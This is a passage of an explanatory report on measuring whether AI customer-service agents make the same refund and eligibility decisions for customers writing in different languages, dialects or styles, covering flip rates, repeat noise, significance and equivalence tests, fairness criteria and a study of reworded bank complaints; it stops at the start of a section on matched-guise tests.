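# Do AI agents make the same decisions for customers who speak different languages?

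## The question and how disagreement between languages is measured

An AI agent for customer service is a program built around a large language model, a system trained to read and write text. The agent can also look up records and act on them, for example by issuing a refund, cancelling a booking or telling an applicant that a benefit does not apply. Companies and public bodies use agents to handle such requests. Because one model can read dozens of languages, one agent often serves all customers, whether they write in formal English, African American English or Tamil. The same policy applies to all of them. The question is whether they also get the same decision when their facts are the same. "Decision" here means the outcome the customer receives, which can be that the request is granted, partly granted, refused, or escalated (passed to a human).

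Little research directly measures whether AI agents make the same decisions for customers who speak different languages. Tests of agents are overwhelmingly in English, and multilingual tests mostly compare final answers, as Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) observe in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from related research on medical recommendations, moral judgements, political questions and complaints reworded within English. Applying any of it to refunds first requires knowing what each number measures.

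### The path of one refund request

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a small artificial shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 tools, which are functions the agent can call to read or change the shop's database. In one test, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis has to choose, and wants to know how much money each option would save.

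Suppose Davis writes in Tamil. The agent must work out what Davis wants, for which items, and which alternative Davis prefers. If a verb could mean either "send back" or "swap", the agent may misread the request. It must also identify Davis by searching the customer records for the name and postcode given in the message. The records hold names in Latin letters, so if Davis types the name in Tamil script, the agent has to guess the spelling. A wrong guess can stop the request before the agent applies any refund rule.

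Once the agent has found the customer, it reads the order and checks it against the policy, both of which are in English. Yao and colleagues built some of their rules into the tools, and these checks work the same way for every customer. For example, a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error whatever the agent believes. Other rules are written only in the policy, and the agent has to apply them by reading. The customer's language matters here because the agent may have to compare an account of events in Tamil with a condition written in English.

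Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the language they reason in may not be the customer's. Mukherjee and colleagues gave eight models the same tasks in 41 languages and recorded the steps each one planned, using tools that existed only as names and could not be run. Even when a task was written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, about 99% of the reasoning consisted of basic Latin characters. Translation was the most used tool in all five public benchmarks the team adapted. When told to stop working through English, the models complied less than 1% of the time. Four of the larger models kept only 71–73% of their usual consistency in choosing steps when the language changed. An agent that starts by translating a complaint can mistranslate it, and tests run in English won't catch that error.

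The language an agent reasons in may matter more than the language of the customer's message. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied the two separately, in English and Chinese, and found that changing the reasoning language shifted models' moral judgements about twice as much as changing the input language. Moral dilemmas are very different from return policies, but a company that varies only the customer's language in its tests, without checking which language the agent reasons in, may still be missing the larger influence.

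Finally, the agent asks Davis to confirm, in another exchange in Tamil, and then calls the return tool with an order number, an item number and a payment method. The database marks the order "return requested", and nothing in the record shows what language anyone used. The agent could instead escalate the case. Language can affect that decision too, because an agent that is less sure of what it has read may hand over a case that it would have settled in English.

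Outcomes can also differ between languages when the agent applies every rule correctly. In an airline test by the same team, a traveller asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The policy does allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the traveller booked the day before, so a good agent refuses the change and offers to cancel and rebook. If an agent refuses the change in both English and Tamil but mentions cancellation only in English, it has followed the rule in both languages, but the Tamil-speaking traveller is left with a useless ticket.

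### Matched cases

To isolate the effect of language, an auditor needs matched cases. A case is the facts of a customer's request together with the policy and records that bear on it. A matched case is written in two or more languages, dialects or styles with its facts unchanged. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) expresses nearly the same idea in symbols. A model M receives a user identity u and a query with content x in language l. It is inconsistent if M(u, x, l₁) ≠ M(u, x, l₂) for some pair of languages, where ≠ means a difference in meaning, not just wording. For a service agent, the order history, policy and date must also stay fixed. The auditor compares decisions, so two replies that give the same refund in different words count as equal.

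Such tests vary language, dialect or style, which may affect an agent's decisions for different reasons. Switching between languages, such as Tamil and English, requires translation. A dialect is a variety of one language with its own grammar and vocabulary; the example researchers use most is African American English. Style is how somebody writes within a single variety, including formality, politeness, spelling and sentence structure. An agent may decide a Tamil case differently because it misread the Tamil. It is less likely to misread a rude complaint in standard English, so if it treats that complaint worse, poor comprehension is probably not the reason, and better translation would not help.

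All of these also carry hints about who is writing. The formal definition above comes from work on this problem, where a model knows the user's stated identity but answers a Spanish-language question as though the user were from Spain. An auditor who wants to test the effect of language has to state the customer's country in the records, identically in every version. Otherwise the agent may reasonably infer a different country from each language and apply different consumer law.

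Medical professionals disagree about whether answers should be the same in every language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports that 57% of medical respondents in the United States preferred answers adapted to the language of the question, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. The case for adapting refund decisions is weaker. The explanation and the advice on where to post the parcel may well need adapting, but a policy that doesn't mention language gives no reason to refund a different amount.

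### Accuracy, approval rates and agreement

An agent can be equally accurate in two languages without approving equally often in both or deciding each case the same way, though people often treat these three findings as interchangeable. Suppose an agent handles the same 1,000 yes-or-no refund requests in English and Tamil, with known correct answers, and gets 900 right in each language. If its 100 errors fall on the same requests in both languages, no decision depends on the language. If they fall on entirely different requests, 200 decisions do. If every English error is a refund granted against the policy and every Tamil error is a refund wrongly refused, the agent approves 200 more requests in English than in Tamil, even though its accuracy is 90% in both.

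*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate model is perfectly consistent on factual questions. A model that only becomes more accurate will therefore also look more consistent across languages. The paper proposes comparing consistency separately among pairs of answers where both are right, one is right or neither is right. This adds nothing for yes-or-no decisions, because two wrong answers must agree and a right and a wrong one must differ. It becomes useful when the decision is an amount, since an agent can wrongly offer a third of the price in English and a tenth in Tamil.

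For the rest, one invented example will do. An agent decides 1,000 matched cases, once in English and once in Tamil.

| | Tamil approves | Tamil refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English approves | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| English refuses | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

The group gap is the difference between the two rates of favourable decisions, here 60% minus 59%, or 1 percentage point. The adverse impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, 59% by 60%, which gives 0.983. The flip rate is the share of matched cases that get different decisions in the two versions. Here it is (50 + 40) / 1,000, or 9%, even though the other two measures show little difference between the groups.

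The figures differ so much because a group gap is a net quantity. Fifty customers lose by writing in Tamil and forty gain, so the gap reflects only the net loss of ten, while the flip rate counts all ninety. If 45 had lost and 45 had gained, the gap would have been zero and the ratio exactly 1, even though the language would still have changed ninety decisions. A group gap can be smaller than the flip rate but never larger.

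The adverse impact ratio also depends heavily on how common approval is. A one-point gap gives a ratio of 0.983 in the invented table, but 0.5 for a benefit that 2% of English and 1% of Tamil applicants receive. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) had AI systems choose remedies for American consumer complaints rewritten in different styles of English. In one system, complaints in a college-educated style won money 0.47 percentage points more often than those in a high-school style. Because that system awarded money in under a tenth of cases, this small gap produced a ratio of 0.947. Across all three systems in the study, every such gap stayed within half a percentage point, yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. These actual decisions show the same pattern as the invented table, though only across styles of English, not across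 languages.

The same thing happens between languages, at least on political questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), eight models answered identical Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. DeepSeek answered yes to between 54% and 60% of them, depending on the language, and gave the same answer in all four languages on only 81.2%. GPT-5.4 answered yes to 46–48% and gave the same answer in all four on 97.9%. Agreement among four languages is a stricter standard than agreement between two, so these figures do not convert into a flip rate for any one pair.

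That study also shows that the yes rate can depend heavily on how cases that end in neither yes nor no are counted. Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Its yes rate in Romansh was 82% with the refusals left out, but would be about 48% if they were counted as no. An auditor of refunds likewise has to decide how to count escalations and partial refunds before seeing the results.

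### Repeat noise

Some of those disagreements might have occurred even if the language had stayed the same. A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it can make different decisions when given the same text twice. Repeat noise is the share of cases in which this happens.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents making clinical decisions change their answer when the case stays the same. The study ran sixteen invented patient cases ten times each and compared every pair of runs. The main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution over controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear pattern by size or vendor. The study gave the models no criteria for the controlled-drugs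 decision, so its instability may partly reflect a vague instruction. Refund policies often contain vague terms too, and "reasonable delay" is likely to produce less consistent decisions than "within 30 days".

The noise is also concentrated in a minority of cases. In that study, 75 of 96 combinations of patient and decision came out the same way in all ten runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a similar pattern at a lower level. It traced small computational differences between runs to the probabilities a model gives each next word, and found that they have little effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Customers with clear cases will therefore usually get the same decision on every run, while borderline cases are decided partly by chance.

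Back to the table. Say the auditor submits the English version of every case a second time, and 6% of decisions change. If Tamil is equally noisy, a switch of language that had no effect at all would still have produced a flip rate of about 6%, and only about 3 of the 9 points are left to put down to language. The reasoning behind the subtraction is short. Let p be the chance that the agent grants a certain request in English and q the chance in Tamil. Two English runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two Tamil runs with probability 2q(1 − q), and an English and a Tamil run with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Multiplying out, Bellibatlu and colleagues obtain

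flip rate = average of the two repeat-noise rates + (p − q)²

for a single case, and the same holds for averages over many cases.

The auditor has to measure the noise in both languages. An audit might find that 9% of decisions differ between English and Tamil, and that 6% of English decisions change when the same request is repeated. If 12% of Tamil decisions change on repetition, the average noise is 9%, and language explains none of the differences. If only 2% change, the average is 4%, and language accounts for the other 5 percentage points. Using the English noise alone can hide even a very large effect. If the agent grants a request with probability 0.6 in English and 0.9 in Tamil, the English and Tamil decisions differ 42% of the time, which is less than the 48% for two English runs.

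Because the formula squares the difference in the chance of approval, a shift of ten percentage points in every case adds only one point to the flip rate, which an auditor could easily miss in the noise. The 3 points in the example might come from Tamil reversing an otherwise certain outcome in 3% of cases, or from a shift of about 17 points in every case, up in some and down in others, so they can't be read as 30 identifiable customers. To tell the two possibilities apart, the auditor would have to run each case many times in both languages.

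Most systems have a setting called temperature that controls randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next word. In the clinical study, this setting removed all the noise for three of four models running on the researchers' own machine and most of it for the fourth. A model accessed through a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. If the agent that customers use runs at a higher temperature, a test at zero also measures different behavior from what they encounter. At zero, a drop in the chance of approval from 51% to 49% always reverses the decision. Taking the majority of five runs can also make decisions more consistent, but it removed only 39% of the main model's noise.

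Audits that report repeat noise are still rare. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports its estimates with both the repeat noise and the smallest effect the test could have detected.

### Gaps that chance could explain

Ten more approvals in English than in Tamil might be luck. The usual way to check is McNemar's test, which is made for yes-or-no outcomes in matched pairs. It ignores the 910 cases decided alike, since they carry no information about which language does better. If the agent favours neither language, each of the other 90 is equally likely to fall on either side, as with 90 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

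z = (50 − 40) / √(50 + 40) ≈ 1.05

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the agent favours neither language. It is about 0.29 when calculated from the normal curve, which approximates the coin tosses, and that is well above the customary 0.05 threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test over 9,595 scenarios. They recommend either the simple formula above or a "mid-p" variant, which also gives about 0.29 here. They advise against the traditional exact test, which would give about 0.34, because it is too cautious. All three versions lead to the same conclusion in this example, but the choice can matter when there are few flips.

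Matching cases makes the estimated difference in approval rates more precise. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 customers, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 2.2 points. With matched cases it is 0.95. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows the same benefit for comparisons between models on 164 programming problems. In an unpaired test, two models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to count as significant. Pairing reduced this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang also separates the noise from variation between repeated answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. More runs reduce only the first kind, so an auditor who runs the same 50 refund requests a thousand times still has the uncertainty that comes from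 testing only those 50.

McNemar's test checks only whether decisions change more often in one direction than the other. If 45 change one way and 45 the other, z = 0, as it does for any even split. The test can therefore miss a real effect that helps some Tamil customers and hurts others. The Swiss ballot study ran 48 of these tests, one for each pair of languages in each model, and found significant differences only for Llama and Mistral after correcting for the number of tests. DeepSeek showed none, although it gave the same answer in all four languages on barely four questions in five.

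A p-value of 0.29 means that the data are compatible with no gap, but they may be equally compatible with one large enough to matter, so it also does not establish that the gap is small. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call this confusion one of the most widespread misreadings in science and recommend an equivalence test instead. The auditor first sets bounds within which a gap would be too small to matter, then uses two one-sided tests to try to rule out a gap beyond either bound. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the bounds, and the auditor can then conclude that the gap is too small to matter.

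For the 1,000 cases, that interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.6 points. An auditor who had set the bound at 3 points could declare the two languages equivalent in their approval rates. With a bound of 2 points, the result is inconclusive because it establishes neither a gap nor the absence of one. The conclusion therefore depends on the bound, which the auditor cannot get from statistics. Even a 2-point gap would amount to 20,000 refunds a year for an agent that handles a million Tamil requests annually.

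Priest set bounds of 1 point for the gap and 0.80 for the adverse impact ratio after seeing the results, and so treats them as descriptive benchmarks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter design from earlier work on model quality, with bounds fixed in advance, a comparison of the same model with itself to measure the noise, and positive controls. A positive control is a change in the facts that should change the decision, such as moving a purchase outside the return period. Positive controls are needed because an agent that refuses every request in every language would otherwise pass any equivalence test.

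### The fairness criteria behind the measures

The flip rate comes from the idea of individual fairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires that any two people who are similar for the purpose at hand receive similar treatment. A decision procedure M assigns each person x a set of probabilities over outcomes, and the difference between the probabilities for x and for y must not exceed d(x, y), a measure of how different the two people are in relevant respects. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that d is hard to define, and want it to be public and open to argument, perhaps set by a regulator. Matched cases avoid most of this difficulty, because if language is irrelevant to a refund, the distance between the two versions is zero and the chance of approval must be identical. The requirement applies to probabilities rather than individual decisions, so an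 agent satisfies it if it tosses the same coin for a borderline request in English and in Tamil, or even if it tosses a coin for everybody. Repeat noise therefore doesn't violate individual fairness in this sense, although a customer who is refused by chance may still consider it unfair.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Applying this definition requires a causal model of what group membership affects. In the paper's example, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but drive no worse, the price is unfair to them even though the insurer never looks at ethnicity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a measure of this kind, the share of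 people whose outcome would change if their group did. The flip rate between matched cases is similar but narrower. Growing up with Tamil may affect where people live, what they buy and whether they know to keep a receipt, and translating the message changes none of this. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own design, which swaps a line of text describing the patient and so tests only sensitivity to that line. A full counterfactual would include such effects, but it would be easier to dispute because somebody has to choose which imagined world to compare with, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses.

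The simplest criterion is demographic parity, or equal group rates, which requires the probability of a favourable decision to be the same in each group. The group gap and the adverse impact ratio are both based on it. Differences in rates are hard to interpret in a company's live records, since Tamil-speaking customers may bring different requests. Matched cases avoid this problem because the requests are the same in both languages. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any procedure that meets the counterfactual criterion also meets demographic parity, and that a procedure that meets demographic parity needs only a trivial change to meet the counterfactual criterion. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Dwork and colleagues had earlier objected that a firm can achieve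 equal rates while choosing the wrong people within a group. A related criterion, equality of opportunity, meets part of this objection by comparing approval rates only among people who deserve approval. In the refund example, this requires an answer key showing who was owed a refund. Suppose the policy entitled all 50 of the customers approved only in English to a refund, and none of the 40 approved only in Tamil. In Tamil, the agent would then have refused 50 refunds that were owed and granted 40 that were not, but the group gap would still be one point.

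## Refund decisions when the same complaint is reworded

Priest's study of American bank complaints is one of the closest experiments to an ordinary refund request. A model reads a customer's description of a dispute and decides whether the bank should do nothing, put something right or pay. The study varies only the style of the English, so it measures how much a decision about money depends on wording when the model has nothing to translate. It can't show what would happen to a complaint in Tamil. The models also decide from the complaint alone, without looking up records or asking questions.

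### Thirty-six versions of each complaint

The complaints come from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that handles complaints about banks and lenders. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles. The instructions for each style described a writer with a different combination of age (young or old), location (city, suburb or country), education (high school or college) and socioeconomic status (low, middle or high). The models had to keep every fact, allegation and request, and change only vocabulary, sentence structure and tone. Linguists call this a matched-guise test, and have long used it to study how listeners judge a speaker when only the manner of speaking changes.

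Each GPT model then decided the complaints it had rewritten, so a difference between the models may come from the rewriting as well as the deciding. A third system, Jev, decided both sets. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, describe it as a commercial model that takes a case and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. They ran 346,009 requests for under $10. A company that uses Jev needs a rule for turning these probabilities into payments. Priest had Jev pay whenever the probability it gave to paying money passed a cut-off, set so that Jev paid exactly as often as the GPT model did on the same texts.

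Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then registered the hypotheses and the analysis in a time-stamped record and ran that analysis once on 1,000 new complaints (72,000 rewritten texts). Registration stops a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting the most striking one, but it applies to only some of the results. Priest registered a prediction about the direction of the style effects, but chose the analyses of money gaps, flip rates and sources of variation after seeing the registered results.

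### Small gaps and fragile awards

Complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies. There was no detectable difference between city, suburban and rural styles. The largest group gap in money awards on the 1,000 held-out complaints was 0.47 percentage points, for education with GPT-4o-mini (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83).

The gap is larger when the 2,000 exploratory complaints are included. GPT-4o-mini then paid refunds 0.84 points more often for complaints in high-status styles than for those in low-status styles, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.11 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.917. "Within half a point" therefore describes one sample and is not an upper limit on the effect.

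The flip rates for money are also low, between 2.6% and 6.3%, because these systems seldom award money, so in most pairs neither version gets any. A more informative measure is the share of winning customers who would have lost with different wording. GPT-4o-mini awarded money for 8.6% of texts, and two versions of one complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time. If a customer's own version and an alternative are both picked at random, the customer's version wins and the alternative loses in half of those cases, or 1.9% of all pairs. Dividing 1.9 by 8.6 gives 22%, so more than a fifth of the winners would have received no money if they had written the same complaint in another of the 36 styles. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other systems.

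| System | Texts awarded money | Flip rate for money | Awards lost in another style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev, on GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

For 85% of complaints, GPT-4o-mini made the same decision about money in all 36 styles. For the other 15%, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about a quarter of the time.

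In other tests of Jev and similar models, averages also stayed stable while individual answers changed. *SecJev* (2026) tested four sizes of model on cybersecurity decisions, using 1,400 pairs of original and paraphrased questions. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by less than one point in every size but changed between 1.6% and 4.6% of the answers. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), Jev priced a car for buyers with 125 different names. Average prices for the six ethnic and gender groups differed by at most about $20, on a scale that spanned $2,145. In another task from that paper, Jev chose between two safety programmes, and reversing the order of the options cut the share of answers that favoured the more effective one from 99.6% to 65.6%.

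### How much is repeat noise

Some of the flips in the complaint study would have happened without any rewording. When Priest resubmitted all 36 versions of 100 complaints two days later, about 2.8% of the decisions changed, even though GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature zero. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the likely reasons. A commercial service processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the other requests in the batch slightly alter the computed probabilities. Successive requests may also run on different hardware.

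Rewording could account for roughly 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points of the changes in whether the customer gets money. The range is wide because the 3.8% for reworded complaints counts only those changes, whereas the 2.8% for repeats of the same complaint counts any change among the three outcomes, including a switch from no action to a corrected record. Changes in whether the customer gets money could therefore make up anywhere from none to all of that 2.8%. The range is approximate because the two figures come from different samples.

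The effect of rewording is easier to compare with repeat noise across all three outcomes. Priest scores no action as 0, non-monetary action as 1 and money as 2, and reports that GPT-4o-mini's decisions on two versions of the same complaint differed by 0.147 on average across 500 complaints. If every difference were one step, 14.7% of pairs would have received different outcomes. The share would be lower if some decisions jumped two steps, from no action to money, but at most 4.1% of pairs could have done so, because the decision about money changed in only 4.1% of pairs in this sample. So between 10.6% and 14.7% of pairs received different outcomes, roughly four to five times the rate for identical texts. Rewording therefore changes GPT-4o-mini's decisions much more often than repeat noise does, but it is unclear how much it changes decisions about money.

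Priest repeated decisions only for GPT-4o-mini and Jev, so there is no noise figure to compare with GPT-5-mini's flip rate of 6.3%, the highest of the three models.

### Where the variation comes from

Jev's probabilities reveal shifts too small to change a decision. Priest used them to ask why versions of one complaint score differently, with 1,000 complaints in 36 styles from two rewriting models, each scored with the options in six different orders. An analysis of variance then divided the spread in Jev's probability of money within each complaint among its possible sources:

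- 47% came from which model had done the rewriting. For a given complaint, all of one model's versions tended to score higher than the other's.
- 39% belonged to the individual rewrite, mostly its particular choice of words.
- 12% came from the order of the options and from repeat noise.
- 1.6% came from effects of the writer's described background that appeared in both models' rewrites.

A simpler comparison in the same data also shows that rewording a complaint changes Jev's scores by about the same amount whether or not the new wording suggests a different background. When Jev scored the identical text twice, about 2 percentage points of probability moved from one outcome to another on average. Two rewrites for the same background, one from each model, differed by 9.1 points, and two for different backgrounds differed by 9.2.

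The 1.6% describes variation in one system's probabilities, not the share of flips due to social background. No such breakdown exists for the GPT models because they return only a label. The figure may be too low, because each rewriting model wrote only one version per style. If background had an effect in one model's rewrites but not in the other's, that effect would be counted in the 39%.

If real complaints behave like these, the chatbot a customer uses to draft one could matter more than the customer's schooling. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1.1 million CFPB complaints from 2015 to 2024 and found a sharp rise in machine-written text after the release of ChatGPT. They estimate that using a language model raised the chance of favourable relief by 6.9 percentage points, using instrumental variables to try to separate the tool's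 effect from differences between the people who choose it. This estimate and Priest's half a point measure different things, because companies rather than an AI responded to these complaints, and a chatbot may improve a complaint's substance as well as its style.

The group gaps are small but follow a pattern. Priest had Jev rate every text on 19 attributes, then estimated which ones accounted for GPT-4o-mini's preference for college-educated styles. That gap was 0.032 on the 0-to-2 scale. Delivery (features such as vocabulary, grammar and politeness) accounted for 0.014 of it, organisation (such as putting events in order) for 0.010, and content (such as the evidence cited) for only 0.002. The gap was 0.053 where Jev could recognise the intended level of education from the writing, and 0.009 where it couldn't. These are statistical associations between traits that tend to occur together,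 so they can't show that better grammar alone would make a refund more likely.

GPT-4o-mini's decisions varied with cues about the writer's age and education, even though it labelled 96% of the texts as written by a young person and 92% as written by a college graduate. Asking the model about the writer would therefore not have revealed the variation in its decisions.

### Do the systems respond to the facts?

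As positive controls, Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit 200 complaints in two ways. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer a specific sum. The other made the problem the customer's own mistake or something the customer had clearly agreed to. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often after the favourable edit than after the unfavourable one.

On the three-outcome scale, the difference between the edits was 49 times GPT-4o-mini's largest style gap, 75 times Jev's and 387 times GPT-5-mini's. The last ratio is so high mainly because GPT-5-mini's largest style gap was only about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 2. All three ratios understate the effect of wording, because gains and losses cancel out in a group gap. Compared with the typical difference between two versions of the same complaint, regardless of direction, the edits had about 11 times as much effect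 on GPT-4o-mini and 13 times as much on Jev, so facts still mattered far more than wording, but by a much smaller margin.

The edits were also obvious, since a sentence stating that the bank made an error, with a letter to prove it, nearly gives the model the answer. The controls show that the models don't ignore what they read, but not that they weigh subtle facts correctly. A third edit multiplied every dollar amount by ten, or added a $2,000 loss if the complaint gave no amount. The GPT models then awarded money 6 to 12 percentage points more often, although a larger loss doesn't make the bank more responsible.

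Some rewrites may have altered facts they were supposed to keep, which would make some of the changed decisions correct. To check this, two models that had taken no part in the decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared 36 versions of each of 40 complaints with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could reasonably affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 found one in 11.7%. Both caught at least 98% of the deliberate fact edits, so they could detect large changes. But they rarely flagged the same ordinary rewrites, and only 1.8% were flagged by both. No human checked which model was right.

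Changed facts seem to explain little of the instability, at least the changes that the two models could find. If flags fall independently, between about 7% and 22% of pairs contain at least one flagged rewrite, which is more than enough to account for every pair with different decisions about money. Priest therefore removed every rewrite that either model had flagged or whose dollar amounts didn't match the original. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for money on these complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%. The estimate for Jev is rough, and its confidence interval includes reductions of up to 45%.

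### Rewriting every complaint in one plain style

If the gaps come from how complaints are written, a company could try to remove them by rewriting every complaint in the same style. Priest tested this on 500 complaints. Before any decision, GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 36 versions in plain, polite standard English with events in chronological order. The education gap in its own decisions then fell by 94%, from 0.031 to 0.002 on the three-outcome scale, and the status gap fell by 87%, from 0.024 to 0.003. The system remained almost as sensitive to the positive controls as before.

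The improvement in payments was less complete. GPT-4o-mini's education gap in money awards fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, but its status gap fell only from 0.80 to 0.42. Priest also compared new decisions on 100 of the complaints, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm either reduction on the three-outcome scale.

The same plain texts reversed two gaps in Jev's decisions. Jev had slightly favoured older and college-educated styles before the rewriting, and it favoured younger and high-school styles by nearly as much afterwards. The writers' described background still accounted for 32% of the variation in vocabulary among versions of the same complaint, down from 72%. A company that had tested the rewriting step only with GPT-4o-mini and then switched to Jev would have introduced a new bias.

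The rewriting also didn't clearly make individual decisions more consistent. For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between two versions went from 0.147 to 0.138, a change that chance could explain. This makes sense because the rewriting step turns 36 different texts into 36 different plain texts, each of which is another paraphrase, and the decider is sensitive to paraphrase. Priest also tried using three standard styles and taking a majority vote, which triples the cost. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for money went from 4.1% to 3.6%, again within the range of chance. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six option orders barely changed its flip rate, from 3.3% to 3.2%.

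Standardising also has drawbacks. At least one of the two checking models found a significant change of fact in 6.5% of the plain versions. The plain versions were also less emotional, and distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable and needs extra care. Priest recommends using the plain version only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human review. Companies that translate every message into English before deciding are also rewriting it, so they could likewise change the gaps between groups without making individual decisions more stable.

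### Other prompts, larger models and real customers

Every result depends on a prompt stating that 66% of complaints need no action, 31% need a non-monetary correction and 3% need money. These shares describe how companies responded to past complaints, which may not be what they owed. The shares also vary over time. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) reports that the share of CFPB complaints ending in monetary relief fell substantially after 2020 and stayed low. The GPT models still awarded money three to four times as often as the 3% given in the prompt. Without these figures, the systems might well award money more often, leading to more flips and wider gaps, but nobody has run that comparison.

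Telling an agent what manner to adopt can also change its refund decisions. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested retail agents on requests where the store's policy was ambiguous. In all four models, agents told to be direct refused most often, and agents told to be very helpful refused least often. The results of an audit that uses only one prompt therefore depend on that prompt as well as on the model.

The GPT deciders are also small and far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models may be more consistent. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models grade the work of human contact-centre staff from 3,000 real transcripts. When they changed details that shouldn't matter, such as an employee's name, politeness or formality, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no grades flipped, with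 lower rates in larger models. Those rates include flips that would have happened on a repeat run anyway, and they concern employees rather than customers. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested repetition alone, putting 50 medical dilemmas to twelve models ten times each at a temperature that allows plenty of randomness. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, even though physicians often disagreed about them. Neither study shows how large models would decide reworded refund requests, but both suggest that we shouldn't assume Priest's flip rates apply to them unchanged.

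English is probably an easy language for these systems. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev and the two open models they compared it with were all less accurate in languages with little training text, so misread complaints could cause more refund decisions to flip in those languages.

Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, found that CFPB complaints from low-income and African American postcodes were 30% less likely to end in financial restitution. In *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, Haendler and Heimer (2025) studied nearly two million complaints and put the average successful payout at $1,470. Differences in what customers write explain part of the gap. In the 2025 paper, customers with higher incomes and more education more often asked explicitly for a refund, alleged fraud and attached documents. Priest's rewrites hold all of that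 fixed, as a test of wording must, so an agent could pass such a test and still pay richer customers more often because they know what to ask for.

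## Eligibility, loan and compensation decisions when dialect, fluency or language changes

Priest's rewritten complaints were all in standard English, and the gaps in money awards between styles were below one percentage point. But many customers write in a dialect, make frequent mistakes or use another language. Researchers have tested these larger differences on loans, benefits, immigration cases and small cash offers. In all of these experiments, a model answers a single question and can't look up records or ask the customer anything, so they test the judgement an agent relies on, not a complete agent.

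### Matched guises and African American English

The matched-guise test that Priest and most dialect experiments use comes from a study that Wallace Lambert and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal published in 1960. Listeners heard the same message in French and in English and rated each speaker's intelligence, kindness and other traits. They thought they were hearing different people, but one bilingual speaker had recorded both versions, or "guises".

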